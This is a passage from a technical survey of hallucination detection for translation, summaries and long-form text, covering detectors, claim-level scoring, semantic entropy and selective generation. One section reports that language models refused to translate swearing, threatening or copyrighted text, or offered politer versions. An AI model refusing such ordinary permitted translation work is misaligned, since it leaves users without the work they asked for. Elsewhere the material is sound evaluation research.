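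Entailment fell to chance on the languages with little data. For Manipuri to English it scored 0.46, slightly worse than ranking the translations at random. The NLI model was probably trained on too little text in these languages to compare meanings. Log-probability hardly changed in performance, because it comes from the translation model itself, which was trained on them. BLASER 2.0-QE, a learned quality estimator built on sentence embeddings that cover many languages, did best in both groups.

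Omissions need different detectors from hallucinations. In translations without hallucinations, log-probability detected omissions barely better than chance, with an average score of 0.56 across all translation directions. A model can assign high probability to every word of a translation that leaves out half the source. The best score, 0.77, came from a version of source contribution that measures how much the model used each source word.

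The attention detector did worst on hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.53, although it had reached 0.87 on the German-English model. In NLLB-200, most attention heads put about 75% of their weight on the end-of-sentence marker, which looks abnormal even when the translation is good. Removing the marker from the calculation barely helped, so this may not be the whole explanation.

Another option is to train a detector for one language pair. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, did this for Sinhala-to-English translation. They had no labelled hallucinations, so they corrupted correct English translations by changing numbers, swapping names, replacing words with their opposites, exchanging subject and object, or sampling a new version with a lot of randomness. They then trained a multilingual model to mark the altered words. On held-out examples of the same kind, the model's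 AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for both LaBSE and log-probability. Changed numbers were among the easiest errors to find.

Since all the corruptions were edits to English text, the detector might have learned to spot odd English without using the source. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke checked this by pairing correct translations with the wrong Sinhala sentence. The detector flagged all of these translations, but only 4.5% of them when they were paired with the right sentence. However, a version trained without any sources still reached 0.85, so the artificial errors can be detected to some extent from the English alone.

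It is unclear how well the detector finds real errors. When Dale and colleagues weakened NLLB-200's attention to provoke hallucinations, source contribution detected them better than log-probability did, but it was worse at detecting natural ones. The Sinhala detector also raises false alarms, such as flagging a harmless paraphrase or an English subject that Sinhala grammar allows speakers to omit.

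Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran it on 1,485 translations from each of eight systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 per system. Nobody has labelled these outputs, so the counts aren't error rates. For the strongest systems, though, the flags were only weakly related to low log-probability. If the flags are mostly right, the errors that remain in stronger systems are often made with high confidence, much like the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues found in question answering.

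A developer should therefore test a checker on each language pair separately. The same applies to detectors that read a model's internal state, which also lost accuracy when Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) moved them between English and Arabic in *CrossHallu*, although the task there was question answering.

### Moving attention detection to summaries

In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) tested whether attention can also reveal unfaithful summaries. They first returned to the German-English data and examined attention at every layer and step. In correct translations, attention moved around the source a lot at first and then settled, while in hallucinated ones it was concentrated from the first word and moved less. A new score for how consistently the model returns to the same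 source position had an AUROC of 0.957 on full detachment but was at chance on repetition.

On 1,116 news summaries with human labels, attention scores from the summarisation model T5 reached a balanced accuracy of 57.4%, little better than guessing, while MiniCheck reached 72.1%. The 57.4% is probably too high, because the threshold was chosen on the test data. A classifier trained on attention scores from one news dataset got 44.2% on another, which is worse than guessing.

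Onyshchuk and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing between ignoring the source and misusing it. Attention scores show when a model has stopped using the source, for example when it produces a sentence about friendly staff from a source that describes a view. But if a model translates "voted by seven to four" as "voted unanimously", it may have attended to exactly the right words and made its mistake later, where attention scores can't detect it.

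This fits the translation results, where the simple concentration score fell from 0.937 on full detachment to 0.629 on strong detachment. But Onyshchuk and colleagues didn't sort the unfaithful summaries by cause, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Another possible reason is that the summaries came from a range of systems, and T5's attention while reading a summary may differ from that of the model that wrote it.

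If the explanation is right, attention-based checks should also miss most mistranslations, since a model that translates "platform 3" as "platform 5" has probably still attended to "platform 3". An entailment check compares the source with the finished translation, so it can catch both kinds of failure.

### How large language models go wrong

A language model has to infer from its instructions that it should translate, and sometimes it does something else. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination rates in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model. It counted a translation as hallucinated if another language model judged it unfaithful, which included output in the wrong language, empty output and refusals. The rate was 19% from English into Chinese, 29% into Russian, 31% into Japanese and 42% into Arabic.

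These rates are no guide to current large models, but their cause is informative. Wu and colleagues found internal features that were active when the model began to translate. Strengthening one of them cut the Chinese rate from 19% to 10% and also helped in the other three languages. So in many of the failures, the model could translate the sentence but had not started to.

Vasileva and Sim, who work at the translation company Language Weaver, describe such failures in commercial use. One model responded to a sentence that contained swearing with an apology for not translating it and an offer to translate a politer version. Others refused to translate threatening language or copyrighted text. When asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, a model returned a note that a fraction needed no translation, followed by a translation. Models also put phrases like "Translation into Italian:" before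 a correct translation.

Refusals and comments are fairly easy to catch. Vasileva and Sim's alignment checker matches each word of the translation to words in the source, and flags the translation if two or more words in a row have no match. In a public set of translations by large language models, it found all 54 overgenerations (their term for output with added content), and 89% of its flags were right. This was an easy test, because most of the overgenerations were refusals or explanations, and the correct translations in the set were ones that people had given full marks.

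Output in the wrong language needs a separate check. Cross-lingual similarity and entailment are meant to ignore a text's language, so a source sentence returned untranslated would pass both. LaBSE gave "Kemet." and "Kemet." a similarity of 1.00, which was right because a name can stay unchanged, but the same score would be wrong for a whole untranslated paragraph. A language identifier can catch these cases with little compute.

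The attention detectors are harder to reuse with large language models, because most of these models have no separate cross-attention component and many providers don't expose a model's internals. This is partly why Vasileva and Sim work with alignments, which need only the source and the translation.

### Telling an explanation from an invention

The additions that are hardest to detect are a few words long and fit their context. In one of Vasileva and Sim's examples, an English sentence refers to "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming the country, and the Dutch translation specifies North Korea. The writer may well have meant North Korea, but the sentence doesn't establish that, and naming the wrong country could do real harm.

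Human translators also add words when readers would otherwise be confused, a practice called explicitation. Vasileva and Sim found language models doing this well: "NSW" became "New South Wales" in Italian, "A&E" became the Italian for "emergency room", and "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner".

Ding and colleagues' distinction between out-dependent and fabricated sentences helps with some of these cases. Anyone who knows Australian abbreviations can confirm "New South Wales", so the source and general knowledge together entail it. General knowledge can't show whether Al's is a shop or a bar, or which country has the missiles, but the rest of the document might, so a checker should probably receive the surrounding text as well as the sentence. As with added facts in summaries, whether explicitation counts as correct depends on how the translation will be used.

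Current detectors can't make the distinction reliably. Vasileva and Sim tested two of them on 197 English-Italian translations, 22 of which had small additions.

| Detector | Additions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Quality estimator trained on artificial overgenerations | 4 of 22 | 0 |
| Alignment checker | 17 of 22 | 59 |

LaBSE was also inadequate for additions this small. The alignment checker missed five additions because they were shorter than its two-word minimum. For example, one translation added "breathtaking" to the description of a sea view. Lowering the minimum to one word produced too many false alarms.

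Only 3 of the 59 false alarms were caused by explicitation. The others came from alignment errors and ordinary differences between languages, as when "get" became a three-word Italian phrase meaning "will have available". On this set, better alignment would prevent more false alarms than a rule for recognising explicitation. This may not hold for newer models, since language models from 2023 wrote these translations, while the good examples of explicitation came from models in 2025.

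If a selective generator withheld the translations that the alignment checker flags, the share of returned translations with an addition would fall from 11% to 4%. However, it would withhold 39% of all translations, and more than three quarters of those would have no addition. Vasileva and Sim suggest sending flagged translations to human editors instead. The ones that the editors accept could then be used to train a detector to learn which additions are harmless.

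## Checking open-ended text claim by claim

When a model writes a biography or an explanation from a short prompt, there is no source document to check it against, and comparing it with a single reference text shows little about its accuracy. In this section, a hallucination is a false statement about the world.

Since one text can contain dozens of statements, most checkers work in three steps:

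1. Extract the claims from the text.
2. Score each claim.
3. Combine the scores, for instance by averaging them into a score for the whole text, or by removing the claims that score badly.

Checkers differ most in how they score a claim. Some compare it with outside evidence, such as Wikipedia or search results. Others compare it with other texts the same model writes for the same prompt. Only outside evidence can expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

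### Splitting a text into claims

Sentences are usually too long to label as true or false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people split biographies written by ChatGPT into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 atomic facts, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported ones. For example, a sentence about an invented person, "Edith Marlow, an architect born in 1931, designed public libraries", makes three claims, and the date could be wrong while the rest is right.

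Language models now do most of this splitting, and they do it well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 texts. Only one misstated the text, while 13 others were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. The model missed three claims.

As with summaries, the usual remedy is to restore the missing names. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instructs the extracting model to replace every pronoun with what it refers to. Other checkers rewrite vague claims in a separate step. Song and colleagues' VERISCORE avoids this extra step by reading the neighbouring sentences during extraction, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out.

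Replacing pronouns doesn't help when the context is false. If a biography invents a prize and then describes the ceremony, there is no real ceremony to check the description against. Min and colleagues' annotators labelled such claims irrelevant, and these claims lowered the text's score just as unsupported ones did.

*EAVer* (2026) evaluates claim extraction separately because a claim that the extractor misses is never scored. It matches the extracted claims one to one with an annotated list, so missed claims and needless splits both lower the extractor's score.

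### Comparing claims with outside evidence

FActScore is the share of a text's atomic facts that a chosen knowledge source supports:

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[C supports a],

where A is the list of facts in the text y, C is the knowledge source, and the sum runs over each fact a in A. A model's score is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Refusals don't count, so the score has to be read together with the share of prompts answered, much as an error rate has to be read together with coverage.

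Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators then checked every fact against Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per biography.

| System | Prompts answered | Facts per text | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

These systems are long out of date, but two patterns in the results are still useful. Accuracy fell sharply for less famous people, from 80% to 16% in ChatGPT's case. It was also lower for facts near the end of a text, possibly because early mistakes lead to later ones.

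The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia mostly meet these assumptions. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. Single Wikipedia sentences contradicted 13 of them, 7 weren't mentioned on the relevant pages, 5 were subjective, and 3 were annotators' mistakes, typically because the evidence was on a different page. Facts that people mark as unsupported are therefore not always false.

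The automatic version of FActScore retrieves passages from the knowledge source and has a language model judge each fact. It reproduced the human scores with an error below 2%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version of the same procedure.

Wikipedia has no page for many topics, so Wei and colleagues' Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE, 2024) uses Google Search instead. A language model splits the text into facts, rewrites vague references, drops facts that are irrelevant to the prompt, searches for evidence on each remaining fact and judges whether the results support it. Song and colleagues object that the relevance filter also removes many checkable claims, which means that any false ones among them don't count against the text's score.

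The original SAFE used GPT-3.5 as its judge and reported F1@K, where K is the target number of supported facts. *HalluLens* (2025) cites results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with a target of 64 facts but only 66.4 with a target of 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with the 64-fact target because it didn't supply enough facts.

Newer checkers keep most of this procedure but try to make it cheaper or improve the evidence. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, extracts claims from larger chunks of text, reads longer passages than search snippets, and skips searching when the judging model is already confident. EAVer trains an agent to group related claims so that one search can serve several, and it also searches only when its confidence is low. Skipping searches saves money, but it could miss the confident mistakes that outside evidence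 is best at catching.

Developers can also keep an old pipeline and replace the judge model. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs SAFE and three other checkers with GPT-5.4. It checks the claims in summaries against the source document and web pages, so a true detail missing from the source can still pass.

### Comparing claims with other samples

The alternative is to have the model answer the same prompt several more times and count how often the claim recurs. The example below compares the claim "Edith Marlow was born in 1931" with five samples. The samples and probabilities are invented.

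| Sample | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edith Marlow, born in 1931, was an architect who designed public libraries. | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2. Edith Marlow (born 1931) was an architect. | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 3. Edith Marlow, an architect born in 1934, designed public libraries. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 4. Edith Marlow was an architect who designed public libraries. | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
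| 5. Edith Marlow was an architect. | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The simplest family of scores averages the support from each whole sample:

score(s) = (1/m) Σ η(yⱼ, s),

where s is the claim, yⱼ is the j-th of m samples, and η measures how well the sample supports the claim. Bouchard and colleagues consider three choices for η. With pₑ for the entailment probability and p_c for the contradiction probability, they give these results for the Marlow claim:

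| Measure of support | Formula | Value for samples 1 to 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | pₑ | 0.96, 0.93, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Non-contradiction | 1 − p_c | 0.99, 0.98, 0.03, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Contrasted entailment | pₑ / (pₑ + p_c) | 0.99, 0.98, 0.01, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.62 |

The three scores differ mainly in how they treat samples 4 and 5, which don't mention a birth date. Entailment counts the omission as a lack of support, and non-contradiction counts it as agreement. Contrasted entailment ignores the neutral probability, so its value depends only on the entailment and contradiction probabilities, which are both tiny here. LUQ (2024) applies contrasted entailment to each sentence, and LUQ-atomic applies it to each atomic fact.

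#### Matched units

An NLI model may overlook one relevant sentence in a long sample. Matched-unit scores therefore split the samples as well, and compare the claim with the best-matching piece of each:

score(s) = (1/m) Σ max η(s′, s),

where the maximum is over the pieces s′ of sample yⱼ. This makes sense for entailment, since one supporting piece is enough. It works badly with non-contradiction. Sample 3 gives the wrong year, but its claim that Marlow was an architect doesn't contradict "born in 1931", so the maximum is close to 1. Any sample with one unrelated sentence would count as agreeing. Bouchard and colleagues applied this combination to sentences, and its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.60.

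#### Graph centrality

Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed collecting the distinct claims from all the samples and drawing a graph. Each claim is a point, each sample is a point, and a line connects a claim to every sample that entails it. A claim near the centre of the graph is more likely to be true. One measure of this is closeness centrality:

closeness(s) = (m + 2(n − 1)) / Σ dist(s, v),

where n is the number of claims, dist(s, v) is the number of lines on the shortest path from s to another point v, and the sum is over all other points. The numerator is the smallest total distance possible, so a claim that every sample entails gets 1.

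The five samples contain four distinct claims, which gives a numerator of 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. "Born in 1931" is one step from each of samples 1 and 2 and three steps from each of the other samples. It is two steps from each of the claims about architecture and libraries, and four from "born in 1934". These distances add up to 19, so its closeness is 11/19 = 0.58.

| Claim | Samples that entail it | Share of samples | Closeness |
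|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow was an architect. | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Marlow designed public libraries. | 1, 3, 4 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Marlow was born in 1931. | 1, 2 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Marlow was born in 1934. | 3 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

In this small graph, closeness ranks the claims in the same order as a simple count. In larger graphs the two rankings can differ, because closeness also depends on which other claims appear in the supporting samples.

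### Asking the model about each claim

Samples 4 and 5 don't show whether the model is uncertain about Marlow's birth year, because the model may have written about something else. Farquhar and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to apply semantic entropy to biographies. A regenerated sentence might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next, so the samples could differ even when the model was confident of both facts.

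Their solution was to ask about each claim directly:

1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, given the biography up to that point.
4. The method groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computes their semantic entropy.
5. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions.

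For "In what year was Marlow born?", suppose the new answers are 1931, 1931 and 1934. Counting the original claim, three of the four answers are 1931, so the entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.56. Four different years would give the maximum, 1.39.

Farquhar and colleagues also loosened the test for grouping answers. They group two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" no longer count as a disagreement. If more than half the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set the entropy to its maximum.

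They tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them wrong. Semantic entropy detected the errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, with or without a list of alternative answers. However, after the most doubtful 20% of claims were rejected, asking with the list was slightly more accurate on the rest. Most of the method's mistakes came from poorly targeted questions.

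### A comparison of the four families

Bouchard and colleagues tested all these approaches under the same conditions. They used 500 prompts for biographies and 400 from a new dataset, FactScore-STEM-Geo, for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, five models each wrote one text to be checked and ten further samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia, and GPT-4o agreed with 89 to 92% of the labels for a subset of the claims. The evaluation left out subjective claims.

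The table gives the AUROC of the best score in each family. The last column gives the best result for whole sentences, including the matched-unit scores. Testing the matching of atomic claims would have cost too much.

| Texts | Model | Correct claims | Claim against whole samples | Graph | Questions | Best sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 | 0.678 |
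| Biographies | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.694 |
| Biographies | GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 | 0.695 |
| Biographies | GPT-4o | 79% | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 | 0.652 |
| Biographies | Llama 4 Maverick | 69% | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.716 |
| Science and geography | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.590 | 0.596 |
| Science and geography | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.557 | 0.573 |
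| Science and geography | GPT-4o mini | 68% | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.582 | 0.670 |
| Science and geography | GPT-4o | 74% | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.633 |
| Science and geography | Llama 4 Maverick | 73% | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.578 | 0.626 |

The best claim-level score had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and dataset. Comparing each claim with whole samples was never more than 0.01 behind the best method. Its simplicity also makes it much cheaper than the others. For a text with 25 claims and ten samples, the approximate costs are:

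| Method | NLI comparisons | Calls to a language model after the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole samples | 250 | 11 |
| Graph | 750 | 31 |
| One question per claim, five further answers | 125 | 176 |

The simple method probably needs fewer than ten samples. Going from one sample to three raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five added less than 0.01.

Entailment was the best measure of support in all ten settings. Its average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.70 for contrasted entailment and 0.66 for non-contradiction. So in long texts, a claim that the other samples don't mention is more likely to be wrong, and non-contradiction loses this information because it counts such a claim as supported. Some consistency scores for short answers use non-contradiction, and these results favour switching to entailment when applying them to paragraphs.

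These results may be optimistic for obscure topics. Bouchard and colleagues chose the science and geography subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles, and models tend to make more mistakes about subjects with less coverage.

#### Removing half of the claims

Scores with a modest AUROC, below 0.80, can still improve a text considerably. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. Accuracy also rose by varying amounts with the other models and on the other dataset.

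Filtering also removes correct claims. In an example with 100 claims, 72 are correct. After filtering, 50 claims remain and 45 of them are correct, so the filter has removed 23 of the 28 wrong claims but also 27 of the 72 correct ones. A language model then has to turn the remaining claims back into readable prose, and guaranteeing an error rate for the result requires calibration data.

### When a question has several correct answers

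Question-based scores did worst in the comparison, and one of its examples shows why. A biography describes Katherine Ryan as an actor. A natural question to check this is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. If the model answers "comedian", "writer" and "presenter", all three answers are correct, but with "actor" they form four separate groups, so the entropy is at its maximum. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this but gives away the answer.

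A larger unit can help. If the claim is the full list of Ryan's professions, one can ask which professions Ryan has held, and only the complete list is correct, though two answers could still differ because one omits a profession. The results partly fit this explanation. On biographies, questions about whole sentences did better than questions about atomic claims for all five models, even though sentences were harder for the other methods. On science and geography, whole-sentence questions did better for only two of the five.

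This may also explain why Farquhar and colleagues had more success with questions. Their 150 claims came from 21 biographies of about 440 characters each, which is about seven claims per biography and probably around two per sentence. Bouchard and colleagues extracted about five per sentence. Farquhar and colleagues also asked six questions per claim instead of one, which makes a single bad question less harmful. Nobody has yet varied only the size of the claims, so the explanation remains untested.

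Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that question-based scores can work. Their adaptation of semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85 on long texts written by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, whereas Bouchard and colleagues measured only 0.54 to 0.63 for semantic entropy on atomic claims. Zhao and colleagues used newer models and different prompts, and they had GPT-5 mini judge entailment. Any of these could account for the difference.

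### Newer ways to measure agreement

SeSE measures how regular the pattern of agreement is. For long texts, it starts from a graph like the one above and sorts the claims and samples into nested groups. It then scores a claim by how uncertain it is that a random walk through the graph will reach it. SeSE's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86, up to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy's on the same texts. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare it with closeness centrality, so it is unclear how much the nested groups add to a simpler graph score.

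The groups help SeSE distinguish answers that differ only in detail from answers that conflict. In a short-answer example, one model said Einstein was born in "Ulm, Germany", "Baden-Württemberg, Germany" or "Germany", and another said "Ulm", "Bern" or "Vienna". The first model's answers are all correct, but ordinary semantic entropy was about the same for both models, at 1.39 and 1.34 bits. SeSE was 1.60 bits for the first model and 2.05 bits for the second.

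*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) addresses mistakes that look consistent because the parts of a text have to fit together. In its example, a model gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. The other samples give much the same false account, so counting the samples that support each claim makes the false claims look reliable. But when asked about the profession in a separate conversation, the model gives inconsistent answers.

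IUQ therefore asks up to three questions about each claim without showing the model the original text. The model then estimates how far its answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. One minus the average contradiction is the claim's faithfulness, F. Each unfaithful claim also casts doubt on the claims that follow, through the weight

W(cᵢ) = Σ (1 − F(cⱼ)) e^(−λ(i − j)),

where the sum is over claims j up to and including claim i, and λ controls how quickly the doubt fades. IUQ combines this weight with the share of samples that entail the claim.

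Fan and colleagues tested six models on biographies and on LongFact, a set of prompts about many topics. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that entail the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Word-level entropy of the short answers alone | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The questions helped when combined with the count of samples but were much weaker alone, which agrees with the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues. The gain over simple counting was only 0.02 to 0.03, and IUQ needed about 47% more tokens than the graph method. Carrying doubt over to later claims contributed less than 0.01 of the gain on average.

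*AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) aims to save time by splitting fewer sentences into atomic facts. If a sentence is mostly neutral with respect to the other samples, AGSC compares its average entailment and contradiction probabilities. If they differ by more than 0.1, AGSC splits the sentence and scores its facts. Otherwise it leaves the sentence out. It also sorts sentences by theme and gives the text's main themes more weight. AGSC takes about 60% less time than splitting every sentence. On biographies by GPT-4.1 mini, the absolute correlation between a text's uncertainty and its FActScore was 0.71, compared with 0.57 for LUQ-atomic.

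Leaving out neutral sentences seems reasonable for ranking whole texts, and AGSC performed worse when it gave them a fixed middling score instead. It is riskier for finding individual errors, because a detail that the model invented in only one sample can look neutral and never receive a score.

### True claims that score badly and false ones that score well

A correct fact gets a low score if the model seldom mentions it. Suppose a model can correctly state, when asked, that Marlow taught in Leeds, but includes this in only one biography out of five. The claim's entailment score will be about 0.2, as low as that of a wrong birth year that appears equally often. Luo and colleagues describe a similar problem with the prompt "Tell me about Einstein", where samples may cover academic work, early career or private life. They found that uncertainty scores generally matched accuracy better when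 the prompt specified what to include. A filter based on agreement tends to keep facts that appear in every biography and remove less familiar ones, even when they are true.

False claims can score well when the model repeats them across samples. IUQ may catch a false career that the model invents to fit one early mistake, but like every score based on samples, it misses a misconception that the model repeats when asked directly. When a mistake would have serious consequences, a system should therefore search for outside evidence even if all the samples agree.

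Opinions cause trouble for both approaches. One of the unsupported facts in Min and colleagues' sample was praise for an actor, which PerplexityAI had copied from a journalist's quotation on Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only the claim that the journalist had written it. Sampled responses can also agree that someone was "influential" or "beloved" without making it a fact. Bouchard and colleagues excluded subjective claims, so their AUROCs don't show how well the scores work on them. A deployed system would have to identify such claims before scoring and decide separately whether to keep them, attribute them to someone or leave them out.

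## Choosing a score for accepting or rejecting a whole output

To decide whether to return or withhold a complete summary or translation, a system needs one score per output. The score only has to rank outputs by reliability, because the developer chooses the threshold afterwards. The source-based checks from the earlier sections can provide this score, but most of the scores compared here come from the model that wrote the output.

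| Score | What it measures | Needs word probabilities? | Extra work per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Probability of the entire output | Yes | None |
| Perplexity | Average improbability of each word-piece | Yes | None |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of samples over groups with the same meaning | Not in the discrete version | Several samples and many NLI comparisons |
| Graded pairwise similarity | How alike the samples are on average | No | Several samples and many comparisons |
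| Distance from training data | How unusual the input or output looks to the model | No, but needs its internal vectors | Very little |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate that its output is right | In some versions | One short question |

Perplexity ranks outputs in the same order as the average log-probability described in the section on translation. Much of the evidence on these scores comes from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024). Most of the benchmark's tests measure general quality, so an output that scores badly in them isn't always a hallucination.

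### Why semantic entropy saturates

Semantic entropy groups samples that entail each other. The usual algorithm, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes, goes through the samples one at a time and starts a new group whenever a sample fits no existing group. With long outputs, a single extra detail in a sample is enough to start a new group.

Suppose an article has several optional details, and each sampled summary independently includes each detail with a probability of 80%. Two summaries will both include or both omit a given detail 68% of the time. They will match on all of five details 15% of the time and on all of ten details 2% of the time, so with ten details nearly every sample will differ from all the others.

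If ten samples form ten groups, discrete semantic entropy is always 2.30, whatever the samples contain, and no threshold can separate outputs that all have the same score. The version that uses probabilities still varies, but the grouping no longer contributes anything. LM-Polygraph computes it as

−Σ (|C| / K) log P(C),

where K is the number of samples, |C| is the number in group C, and P(C) is their total probability. With one sample per group, this is just the average of −log P over the samples, an older score called Monte Carlo sequence entropy.

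The number of groups grows with answer length even when answers are short. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 on SQuAD between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and the number of groups. The model's answers averaged only about four words across five question sets.

Graded similarity keeps some of the information that grouping discards. Here are four invented summaries of the Norbridge article:

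1. Norbridge council voted to build a library.
2. Norbridge council voted to build a library on the Bridge Street car park.
3. Norbridge council voted by seven to four to build a library on the Bridge Street car park.
4. On Tuesday, Norbridge council voted by seven to four to build a library on the Bridge Street car park.

Each summary entails the shorter ones, but no shorter summary entails a longer one. They therefore form four groups with an entropy of 1.39, exactly like four summaries that contradict each other. A graded score called DegMat (after the degree matrix of a graph) averages the two entailment probabilities for each pair into a similarity sᵢⱼ and then computes

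uncertainty = 1 − (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ,

with each sample having a similarity of 1 to itself. If the NLI model gives 0.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, every pair has a similarity of 0.5, and the uncertainty is 1 − (4 + 12 × 0.5)/16 = 0.38. Four conflicting summaries with similarities of 0.02 would get 0.74.

DegMat still penalises harmless variety, because two faithful summaries about different facts, such as the vote and the petition, have a similarity near 0.

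Nguyen and colleagues propose a different graded score,

−(1/K) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ),

where τ is a constant. The exponential gives most weight to each sample's closest neighbours, which makes the score less sensitive to one odd sample. They prove that discrete semantic entropy is a special case in which similarity is constant within a group and ignored between groups. With the small model Phi-3-mini, their score ranked outputs better than semantic entropy on average over two summarisation and two translation datasets. Plain word overlap between samples was the runner-up among scores that don't use probabilities, so having a graded comparison may matter more than having a sophisticated one. They didn't test outputs longer than a sentence.

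### From an abstention curve to one number

A quality-versus-abstention curve shows how useful a score is in practice. The evaluator withholds the outputs with the worst scores first and plots the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share withheld. The curve rises early if the bad outputs have the worst scores.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) compares the area under this curve with two others:

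PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random).

The oracle always withholds the worst remaining output. Random withholding leaves the average quality unchanged. A PRR of 1 is as good as the oracle, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse.

Take five invented translations:

| Translation | Uncertainty | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.2 |
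| D | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.4 |

The system withholds E first, then D, C and B. The average quality of what remains is:

| Number withheld | Using the score | Oracle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| **Average** | **0.723** | **0.800** | **0.600** |

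Treating the column averages as areas gives a PRR of 0.123/0.200 = 0.62. But few systems could withhold 80% of their outputs, so researchers often stop the curve at 50%. The first three rows alone give a PRR of 0.39. This is lower because translation C is bad but has fairly low uncertainty, so the system still returns it after withholding two others.

Unlike AUROC, PRR doesn't require a cut-off between correct and wrong outputs, which researchers have often set arbitrarily. But it doesn't measure how many of the returned outputs are wrong, and it depends heavily on the quality measure used.

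### Inputs unlike the training data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022), an early study of selective generation for summaries and translations, examined what happens when users submit unfamiliar kinds of text. Ren and colleagues trained a summariser on BBC articles from the XSum dataset and also ran it on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, personal stories from Reddit, and chat dialogues. For some CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the whole summary was the useless sentence "All images are copyrighted."

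Three crowdworkers rated each of 100 summaries per dataset on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each score and the median rating. This correlation is the share of summary pairs that the score and the median rating rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.

| Score | BBC | CNN and *Daily Mail* | Reddit | Dialogue | All four mixed |
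|---|---|---|---|---|---|
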